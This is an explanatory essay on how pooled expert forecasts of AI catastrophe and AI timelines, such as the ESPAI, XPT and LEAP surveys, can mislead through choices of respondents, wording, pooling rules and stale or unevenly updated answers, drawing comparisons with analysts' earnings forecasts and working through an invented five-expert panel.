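# How aggregated expert risk estimates about advanced AI can mislead decision makers

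## What an expert consensus figure is and how one is built

An expert consensus figure is a single number computed from several experts' separate estimates. Investors rely on such figures for company earnings. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) survey experts about when machines will match people at most kinds of work, and about the chance that such machines will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Nobody can work out that chance by counting past cases, because there are none. Legislators, journalists and the public therefore rely on expert opinion, which usually reaches them as one figure, such as "a median 5% chance of extinction".

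That 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) as the median probability that respondents in the 2023 round gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. Experts can disagree even when their median is called a consensus. In that round, 42% of respondents put the chance below 5% and 38% put it at 10% or more, so only a fifth gave an answer of at least 5% but below 10%, the range that includes the median.

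### The five choices behind the number

The people who compile a consensus figure decide whom to ask, when to ask, what to ask, which answers to count and how to combine them. Each decision can raise or lower the result, but the percentage alone shows none of them. ESPAI's 2023 round is a useful example because its organisers documented their decisions in detail.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. It received answers from 2,778 of them, up from 738 in 2022, when it drew on only two venues. These researchers know the technology at first hand, but they are not trained forecasters, as Grace and colleagues point out, and many may have thought little about the dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found the least concern about catastrophe among those least familiar with AI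 safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing harm. An organiser who invited mostly safety researchers would probably get a higher figure, but not necessarily a better one, since studying AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

The field date is when the experts answered, not when the result was published or quoted. ESPAI's respondents answered between 5 and 24 October 2023. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) came out in January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025, so a reader who goes by the journal's date will think the answers are two years newer than they are. An estimate is stale if its author has not revised it since important new evidence arrived, so a forecast can go stale in a week or stay sound for years. Uneven updating occurs when some members of a panel revise their answers after new evidence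 and others don't. The consensus figure then combines answers that reflect the new evidence with answers that don't.

An expert consensus figure depends on how the survey question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The definitions sound nearly alike, yet the pooled 2023 answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. The risk question asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" leaves out that assumption and the fact that extinction was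 only an example of an extremely bad outcome.

Selective inclusion is any process that makes the estimates a compiler counts differ systematically from those the compiler could have counted. It can happen when an organiser draws up the invitation list or when a compiler discards some replies. The form survey researchers know best is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of it and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but it cannot settle whether the people in each group who did not reply think like those who did.

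To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the 5% figure comes from 2,704 people, the HLMI date from 1,714 and the FAOL date from 774. Random assignment does not bias the answers, but citing all 2,778 researchers overstates how many people answered the questions behind some of the results.

A pooling rule is a formula that combines many estimates into one. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. To pool *n* answers this way, forecasters convert each one to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root and convert the result back into a probability. Different rules can give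 very different results. For example, the same ESPAI answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

A consensus date takes more work to build than a consensus percentage. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average reaches 50%. According to the preprint, they gave the two formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to make a number of judgements in both the fitting and the averaging. A date such as 2047 therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as the respondents' answers.

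### The main sources of AI figures

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on such risks and superforecasters, meaning people with a top record in past forecasting tournaments. They worked in teams through four stages, wrote out their reasoning, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

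Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, or cut the population below 5,000, was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* leads instead with estimates of extinction from every cause, which were 6% for the median domain expert and 1% for the median superforecaster. An extinction estimate attributed only to "XPT experts" could therefore be either the 3% for AI or the 6% for all causes.

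Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some of the groups were also very small. Hadshar reports that nine AI experts gave a median arrival date of 2046 for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a demanding conversation test, while about 33 superforecasters gave a median of 2060.

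The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed the same people every month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose the panel's 339 experts as the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and they disagreed a good deal. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest expected less than a tenth. On the questions where they could calculate it, Murphy and colleagues attribute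 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

A standing panel, unlike a fresh sample, lets researchers compare the answers the same people gave in two survey rounds. The people who answered both rounds form a matched panel, and a change in their combined result cannot come from a change in who took part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a matched panel of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and eighth waves. The ninth wave covered catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

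Lists of p(doom) are the least systematic of the sources. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. A compiler gathers these figures from people's public statements instead of asking everyone the same question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates of 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, about 50% for the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, two long-standing writers on AI risk.

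The events being estimated also vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, lists computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20% alongside the 10–25% given by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Bengio was speaking of AI that "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase mentions extinction, and the two men may have had different events in mind.

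| Source | Organiser | Field date | People | Headline figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | 5–24 October 2023 | 2,778 | Median 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, assuming HLMI | Grace and colleagues |
| XPT | Forecasting Research Institute | June–October 2022 | 169 | AI extinction by 2100: median 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI experts) | Hadshar |
| LEAP, Wave 9 | Forecasting Research Institute | 19 May–10 June 2026 | 339 experts on the panel as of November 2025 | AI catastrophe by 2100: median expert 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
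| Lists of p(doom) | None | Differs for each person | Prominent individuals | 0% to almost 100% | *The Economics of p(doom)* |

The rows give estimates of different quantities, and even identical figures can mean different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* also quotes Metaculus, a website where users post forecasts. In March 2026, its mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%. ESPAI's figure is also 5%, but it is a median. Metaculus users need not be AI researchers, they answered more than two years later than ESPAI's respondents, and their question set a deadline and did not assume HLMI.

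### How investors make and use an earnings consensus

Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share for the current fiscal year and later periods. I/B/E/S, a commercial database, compiles these forecasts into a consensus, typically the mean. *Earnings Estimates, Predictor Specification, and Measurement Error* (Jacobs, Levy and Krask, 1997) shows how investors use the consensus. In December 1996 the database held 22 forecasts for the Aluminum Company of America, with a mean of $3.59 a share. Dividing this mean by the share price of $60.88 gives a forecast earnings-to-price ratio of 0.059, and an investor can rank stocks by this ratio when choosing which to buy. Investors also follow the earnings trend, which is the change in the consensus over the past month divided by the price, and the earnings surprise, which is the gap between what analysts expected and what the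 company reports.

An investor combining analysts' forecasts faces the same choices as the organiser of an AI survey. Jacobs and colleagues ask which average the "mean forecast" refers to. An investor can average every available forecast or only the "flash" ones, which analysts revised within the past six weeks. The investor can also use the median, a trimmed mean, which leaves out the extremes, or the midpoint between the highest and lowest forecasts. I/B/E/S has its own rules about which forecasts count, though it does not always apply them as stated.

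The choice matters more for some purposes than for others. Jacobs and colleagues ranked the thirty Dow Jones industrial stocks by earnings-to-price ratio, once with all forecasts and once with only flash forecasts, and got almost the same order both times (a rank correlation of 0.9996, where 1 means an identical order). When they ranked the same stocks by earnings trend, the correlation fell to 0.427. Over the month, the full consensus for the Aluminum Company fell from $3.64 to $3.59, while its flash mean rose from $3.46 to $3.80. The company ranked 25th of thirty using the full consensus and first using the flash mean.

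That December flash mean came from only two analysts, so part of the contrast may be noise. Jacobs and colleagues still expected recent revisions to be more informative, because an average of all forecasts is likely to include stale ones. If AI surveys behave similarly, the choice of whose answers to count will affect the change in a consensus figure between two rounds far more than it affects the figure's level. This is an inference from share data and may not apply to AI surveys.

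### Why earnings forecasts are a good test case, and where the comparison breaks

Earnings forecasts are useful for studying these defects mostly for practical reasons. Archives keep each analyst's forecast separately, with its date, so a researcher can recompute an old consensus without the stale forecasts. Companies report their earnings within months, and the researcher can then see which version came closer. Data are also plentiful, and Jacobs and colleagues drew on a pool of 3,000 stocks over 81 months.

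There are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no quarterly results to check forecasts against. Even a clear outcome would be weak evidence of whether a single percentage was accurate, since a 5% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not, whereas the error in an earnings forecast of $3.59 a share can be measured in cents. Earnings analysts also all forecast the same quantity for a given company and year, while the AI sources in the table do not.

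Some of an AI panel's forecasts can be scored. Answers to 38 of the XPT's short-run questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This is good evidence about how well participants foresaw near-term progress but much weaker evidence about their extinction forecasts, because someone can misjudge a test score and still be right about whether AI will lead to disaster.

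The XPT's organisers could not score long-run forecasts against outcomes, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Reciprocal scoring cannot catch an error that everyone shares. Superforecasters also scored higher because they predicted other superforecasters well, and these were a fairly small social group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

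Research on earnings forecasts can help find a defect in an AI figure, but it cannot show the size or direction of the resulting error. A survey's dates and respondent list are enough to reveal old answers or missing people, and recomputing the figure without the defect shows which way it moves. Earnings data can show whether such a correction brings a figure closer to the truth, but AI data mostly cannot. Even if old earnings forecasts ran too high, we could not infer from them whether old AI forecasts run too high or too low.

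### An invented panel

Survey organisers seldom publish results in a form that lets readers change one answer and see how the combined figure changes, so this section uses an invented panel of five people. They estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and their answers vary widely, though less than those in published lists of p(doom) estimates.

| Expert | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
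| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

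## Stale inputs: answers older than the evidence

Suppose two members of the invented panel, A and B, answered a year before the other three. Their answers are stale only if relevant evidence appeared during that year. If none did, A's 0.1% and B's 1% are as good as when they were given.

We can use odds to calculate how much a missed piece of evidence matters. An expert who learns something new should multiply their old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if a catastrophe is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if one isn't. Expert D's 20% is odds of 0.25, so evidence with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.5, or a probability of 33%. If D never revises, D's answer is 13 percentage points out of date. The same evidence moves B only from 1% to about 2%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nobody's answer, however many months have passed.

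Nobody can observe these ratios directly, so researchers usually judge how stale an estimate is by its age. Age is a rough substitute, and it works better for estimates of company earnings than for estimates about AI.

### What earnings data show about old forecasts

Among the thirty Dow Jones stocks that Jacobs and colleagues examined, some old forecasts had clearly gone stale, while others apparently had not. In December 1996, I/B/E/S held 25 forecasts for General Motors, 16 of which analysts had revised within the past six weeks. Those 16 averaged $5.65 a share, while all 25 averaged $5.75, so the other nine must have averaged about $5.93. The full consensus had been $6.08 a month earlier, so most analysts had cut their forecasts, but the nine older ones had not yet been updated. For Coca-Cola, analysts had revised only two of 26 forecasts in the past six weeks, but those two averaged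 $1.40, the same as the full set, so there is no sign that the 24 older forecasts were out of date.

In a 1988 study of I/B/E/S data, the accounting researcher Patricia O'Brien compared forecasts of company earnings with the earnings later reported. She found that the single most recent forecast was at least as accurate as the mean or median of all the forecasts. Averaging usually helps by cancelling out individual errors, so one recent forecast can match the average only if its newer information makes up for losing that benefit.

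Jacobs and colleagues looked for a similar effect in share prices, using 3,000 stocks from April 1990 to December 1996. They related each stock's return over the following month to its earnings-to-price ratio using every forecast, and to the gap between that ratio and the one using only recent revisions. If old forecasts held as much information as new ones, the gap would not help predict returns and its coefficient would be close to zero. The coefficient was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for the ratio. This is indirect evidence about accuracy, since share prices move for many reasons besides earnings, but it agrees with O'Brien's result.

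Later researchers have often removed old forecasts before starting their analysis. In *Are all analysts equal?*, Chan, Ikenberry and colleagues (2004) studied about 28,800 forecasts a year from 1984 to 2002 to test whether some analysts are reliably better than others. They scored each analyst on the forecast outstanding six months before the end of a company's fiscal year, and excluded any that had stood for more than 100 days. They also adjusted for the age of the remaining forecasts, because an older forecast can make an analyst look less skilled. After these adjustments, some analysts were still consistently more accurate, but the differences were slight in dollar terms. The 100-day limit was a rule for choosing data and does not show that forecasts become unreliable after 100 days.

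Such limits suit companies, which publish results on a regular schedule, but evidence about AI arrives irregularly. ESPAI's pooled date for a 50% chance of HLMI barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, from 2061 to 2060. It then came forward to 2047 in the fourteen months before October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2016 estimate was therefore still nearly current after six years, while the 2022 estimate was badly outdated after little more than a year.

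### Three delays between an answer and its reader

An AI figure can lose touch with the evidence before publication, between publication and quotation, or inside an average that still counts old answers.

The 2023 ESPAI answers were already two years old when the journal article appeared. Grace and colleagues note that the median date on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus users are not the researchers whom ESPAI surveyed, so this does not show that the researchers' answers would have moved as far, but it does suggest that they had new evidence to consider by 2025.

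A survey can be published years after its answers were collected. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a short questionnaire that 170 of 549 invited experts answered between November 2012 and May 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. A summary appeared in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016. In August 2025 the chapter was posted to a preprint server, where it is dated 2025.

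| Survey | Experts answered | Results appeared | Age of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | November 2012 to May 2013 | 2014, 2016, August 2025 | Over 12 years in August 2025 |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024, October 2025 | 2 years in October 2025 |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | Apparently not yet | At least 23 months in December 2026 |

The experts who gave the 2040 forecast answered a decade before those who gave the 2047 forecast, but the surveys' latest publication dates are August and October 2025, respectively. Readers who sort by those dates may wrongly conclude that experts have become more cautious. The earlier group also answered an easier question, since Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas ESPAI's version must beat human workers at every task.

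A forecast year from an old survey also implies a shorter wait as time passes. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. Their own respondents put the 50% point at 2040, about 27 years ahead. A reader in 2025 who sees "2040" will take it to mean fifteen years away.

A forecast needs updating when time passes without the predicted event. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2022. Suppose someone gave 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040. Once 2022 ended without HLMI, that person should have lowered the chance by 2040 to about 44%, because 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points lay before 2040. Advances in AI since 2013 are a reason to raise the estimate. The old 50% figure reflects neither kind of evidence, and its age doesn't show which should change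 the estimate more.

ESPAI ran a newer round in 2024. Katja Grace, who has led every round, described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, which she posted on 31 October 2025. AI Impacts does not seem to have published them by early December 2026, so the October 2023 answers remain the newest available in the series. The 2024 answers will be about two years old or more when they come out.

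People then keep quoting a result long after it appears. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* quotes ESPAI's date of 2047, thirty months after the respondents gave it. The review does identify the source as a 2023 survey, which is good practice and gives readers enough information to ask what has happened since.

It is harder to say whether 2047 was stale by then. In LEAP's eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. AGI should arrive no later than HLMI, because the institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.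 But these newer forecasts are no earlier than ESPAI's. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that expert opinion had moved far from 2047.

The last delay occurs when compilers keep old answers in an average that carries a current date. ESPAI avoided this in 2023 by collecting all its responses within twenty days. Lists of p(doom) are the most exposed, since each entry dates from when the person made the remark, but the list takes the date of its latest edition. Even a standing panel such as LEAP has a version of the problem, because its monthly surveys do not repeat every question. LEAP first asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and did not ask again until the eighth wave, so the original figure remained the panel's current one for about nine months.

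### Forecasts that went stale within weeks

Forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do can become outdated much faster than a survey can be published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a widely used measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each software task, then reports the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's normal workday. The tasks are cleaner and better specified than most jobs, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

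On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she added some for a possible recent acceleration. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wrote that the forecast was already much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours in February and could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. The January forecast was already stale because new evidence had changed her mind, although nobody could yet check it against the outcome.

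The same problem affected LEAP's eighth wave while the survey was still open. The panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In eighteen days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The published median combines answers given before 8 May, when respondents could not have known this, with answers from the last few days, when they could.

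By November the forecast looked much too low. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The week-long figure is probably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, so it is not directly comparable with LEAP's forecast. But if the 80% horizon has doubled at the same rate since 8 May, it passed 3.4 hours before the end of that month and will be near 14 hours at the end of December, about four times the median expert's forecast. At that rate, it would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. In the spring, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030.

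These are rough extrapolations from a noisy measure. Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection held few tasks long enough to test such a model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure, in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A forecaster who revised after every new result would partly be following measurement error, which is a reason to make only small revisions after a single result. But measurement error is a weak defence of the spring forecasts, given how far the trend has moved since.

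Old forecasts of AI progress sometimes give earlier dates than newer ones. For 15 of the 18 tasks that ESPAI asked about in 2016, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates. Someone who quoted the 2016 answers in 2023 would have made AI researchers seem to expect faster progress on most of those tasks than they then did.

### Removing stale answers from the invented panel

How stale answers affect a consensus figure depends on who gave them. If A and B missed the evidence and the compiler drops them, the invented panel's median rises from 5% to 20%. If the compiler instead drops D and E for missing it, the median falls to 1%.

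| Answers dropped as stale | Answers kept | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 5% | 15.2% |
| A and B | 5%, 20%, 50% | 20% | 25% |
| D and E | 0.1%, 1%, 5% | 1% | 2.0% |
| A and E | 1%, 5%, 20% | 5% | 8.7% |

When opinions are this far apart, dropping a stale answer can give a very different result from updating it. Suppose again that the evidence doubles everyone's odds, and that C, D and E have already taken it into account but A and B have not. If A and B now revise, A goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, B goes from 1% to 2%, and the median stays at 5%. The evidence would have to multiply B's odds by more than five for B to overtake C and move the median. A compiler who instead drops A and B reports a median of 20%. Almost all of that increase comes from removing two sceptics rather than from the evidence they missed.

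This is a smaller problem in earnings data. Chan and colleagues observe that analysts' forecasts tend to converge as the end of the fiscal year approaches. An analyst who has not revised is therefore likely to end up near the others, so dropping the old forecast mostly removes a delay. AI experts show no such convergence. The XPT's participants argued for four months without materially changing each other's views on extinction, so someone who gave a low estimate long ago may well give a low one again today. Giving old answers less weight instead of dropping them reduces this distortion but does not remove it. The only way to separate what A and B missed from what they believe is to ask them again, which is much easier with a standing panel than with a list of public statements.

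### Whether estimates of long-run risk go stale

The age of the answers may seem to matter little for a figure like ESPAI's 5%. Nobody has observed a machine that outperforms people at everything, so a new score on a software test is weak evidence about whether such a machine would destroy humanity. On this view, an old estimate is missing little relevant evidence.

ESPAI's results offer some support for this. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier in the last fourteen months of that period. AI Impacts adds that the median answer to its related questions about extinction has been at least 5% in every round.

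However, a constant median can hide large changes in individual estimates. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. In the invented panel, if D comes down from 20% to 8% and E from 50% to 30%, the median stays at 5% while the mean falls from 15.2% to 8.8%. The 2022 figures come from only 559 people and from fewer venues, so some of the fall may reflect who answered. Still, anyone who quoted the 2022 mean at the end of 2023 would have overstated how worried researchers were. Average concern also fell while HLMI seemed to be getting closer, so news about AI progress is not a reliable guide to whether a stale risk estimate is too high or too low.

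The objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. ESPAI's risk question assumes that HLMI arrives, so evidence about its timing does not directly affect the answer. The XPT asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 without that assumption, so an answer combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives by then with the chance that it then causes extinction. For example, someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of such AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives should answer 3%. If new evidence raises the first number to 90%, the answer should rise to 4.5%, even though the person has learned nothing about how dangerous the AI would be.

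Experts in LEAP's ninth wave gave a higher risk estimate for rapid progress (10%) than for slow progress (2%). Suppose one expert holds both views and, for simplicity, expects progress to be either slow or rapid. If this expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate is 4%. If a run of results like METR's raises that chance to 50%, the estimate should rise to 6%. The expert's old answer would then be two percentage points too low, or a third below the updated estimate.

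Opinions about the long run seem to change slowly. LEAP's matched panel rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The scale measures importance, not harm, so these ratings are only a loose guide to how estimates of catastrophe would have changed.

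On this evidence, ESPAI's conditional 5% from October 2023 could still be close to what AI researchers would say today, though only a newer round can confirm it. The XPT's estimates of extinction by 2100 are more likely to be out of date, because its participants stopped revising them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

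## Uneven updating: when only some experts revise

When only some experts revise their estimates, the others' answers stay out of date, and the combined figure moves only part of the way to where it would be if everyone had revised. Readers who see that the figure has just changed may wrongly assume that it is up to date. In the XPT, by contrast, all participants stopped revising on the same day, so none of their answers reflect later evidence.

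### How far the average falls behind

Suppose that in each period a share *s* of forecasters leave their answers alone and the rest revise fully. If the people who don't revise are a random draw from the panel, their average is still the old consensus, so:

new consensus = *s* × old consensus + (1 − *s*) × fully revised consensus

The fully revised consensus is the average the panel would give if everyone took the evidence into account. If a share *s* of the experts hasn't revised, the new consensus has moved only a fraction 1 − *s* of the way there, so the remaining distance is *s*/(1 − *s*) times the distance just covered. The outcome may also differ from the fully revised consensus, but only by an amount nobody could have foreseen. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) used this relationship in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* to test for slow revision. If some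 forecasters don't revise, the error in the consensus is predictable from its last change, with a coefficient of *s*/(1 − *s*).

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $4.00 a share. Bad news justifies a cut to $3.80, but only half of the analysts revise, so the consensus falls to $3.90. Here *s* is 0.5 and the coefficient is 1, which means the consensus still has to fall by as much as it already has. The coefficient would be 0.25 if a fifth of the analysts didn't revise, and 4 if four-fifths didn't.

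If another random half of the panel revises in the next period and no more news arrives, the consensus drops another five cents, to $3.85. Slow revision produces a run of changes in the same direction, each *s* times the size of the one before. Researchers can look for such a run in forecasts of AI catastrophe, even though they have no outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko 2008), gives some idea of how large *s* might be. They followed the average forecast in three economic surveys after shocks to the economy and found that its errors took roughly six months to a year to halve. If non-revision were the only cause and the effects of the shocks lasted, between 71% and 84% of forecasters would have to leave their answers unchanged each quarter. This is a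 rough calculation, and the rate probably varies, since the 2015 article reports evidence that how people form expectations depends on the state of the economy.

The formula also gives the same average whether every forecaster revises halfway or half of them revise fully, so a lagging consensus on AI risk does not prove that updating was uneven.

Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, used day-by-day forecasts of American companies' revenues to explain two earlier findings. The consensus reacts too little to news while individual forecasters react too much, and revisions are weak predictors of errors in data not used to fit the model. Taipliadis attributes both results to the kind of news involved. When news justified raising a forecast by 1%, the average analyst raised it by 0.03 percentage points too little if the news was public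 and 0.08 points too much if it was private. These errors partly cancel out, so revisions don't predict errors much unless they are split by type of news. The formula is therefore better for judging which way a consensus is likely to move than for correcting it.

### Uneven updating in the invented panel

The formula describes a mean, but many AI risk figures are medians, which can behave quite differently. Suppose new evidence means everyone in the invented panel should double their odds. If they all did, A would rise to about 0.2%, B to about 2%, C from 5% to 9.5%, D from 20% to 33% and E from 50% to 67%.

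| Who revises | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 15.2% |
| Only D and E | 5% | 21.2% |
| Only A, B and C | 9.5% | 16.3% |
| Everyone | 9.5% | 22.3% |

If only D and E revise, the median stays at 5%, about half of what it should be, and a reader would conclude from it that the evidence had changed nothing. The mean moves most of the way to its correct value. If only A, B and C revise, the median is exactly right but the mean barely moves. In this panel the median depends on whether C revises, and the mean depends mostly on D and E.

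The formula fails here because the experts who didn't revise are not a random sample. When only D and E revise, *s* is 0.6, so the mean's remaining rise should be 1.5 times its rise so far. In fact, the mean has risen by 6.0 points and has only 1.1 left to rise, because doubling the odds adds far more percentage points to an answer of 20% or 50% than to one near zero. When only A, B and C revise, the formula gives a ratio of 0.67, but the actual ratio is more than five. To estimate the error, we need to know which experts didn't revise as well as how many.

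### Which stock analysts hold out

Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, found that analysts whose forecasts had differed from their peers' and proved wrong were slower to revise. They compared 130,499 pairs of annual earnings forecasts from I/B/E/S, each pair made by one analyst before and after a company announced its quarterly results. The data covered 6,202 analysts and 3,513 companies from January 1990 to March 2008.

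They illustrate the pattern with two hypothetical analysts forecasting a company's earnings per share. Analyst A expects $1.10 for the first quarter and $4.40 for the year, while analyst B expects $1.00, the median forecast, and $4.00. The company then reports $0.90 for the quarter. A cuts the annual forecast to $4.19 and B cuts it to $3.84. A's cut is larger, at 21 cents against 16, but 20 cents of it reflect the first-quarter shortfall, compared with 10 cents of B's. A has therefore lowered the forecast for the rest of the year by one cent, and B has lowered it by six.

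In Beshears and Milkman's data, analysts whose quarterly forecast matched the consensus moved their annual forecast by 5.7 cents for every extra ten cents of surprise. Analysts whose quarterly forecast was one standard deviation from the consensus, on the wrong side, moved theirs by 3.8 cents, about a third less. They updated less after both good and bad surprises, and more experienced analysts were no less prone to this.

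Holding out could be sensible if these analysts knew something that their peers didn't. Beshears and Milkman tested this by recalculating the forecasts without the extra stubbornness, and the adjusted forecasts were significantly more accurate. The analysts would have done best by responding slightly more to the surprise than their peers in the consensus did.

They also checked whether clients reward analysts for showing conviction. *Institutional Investor* magazine ranks analysts each year by surveying their clients, and ranked analysts tend to earn more. A typical analyst without a previous award had a 4.0% chance of being ranked, and a one-standard-deviation increase in stubbornness after being wrong lowered that chance by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it is evidence against the idea that analysts are stubborn because it raises their pay. Beshears and Milkman think a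 more likely cause is escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with a past decision because one has already defended it.

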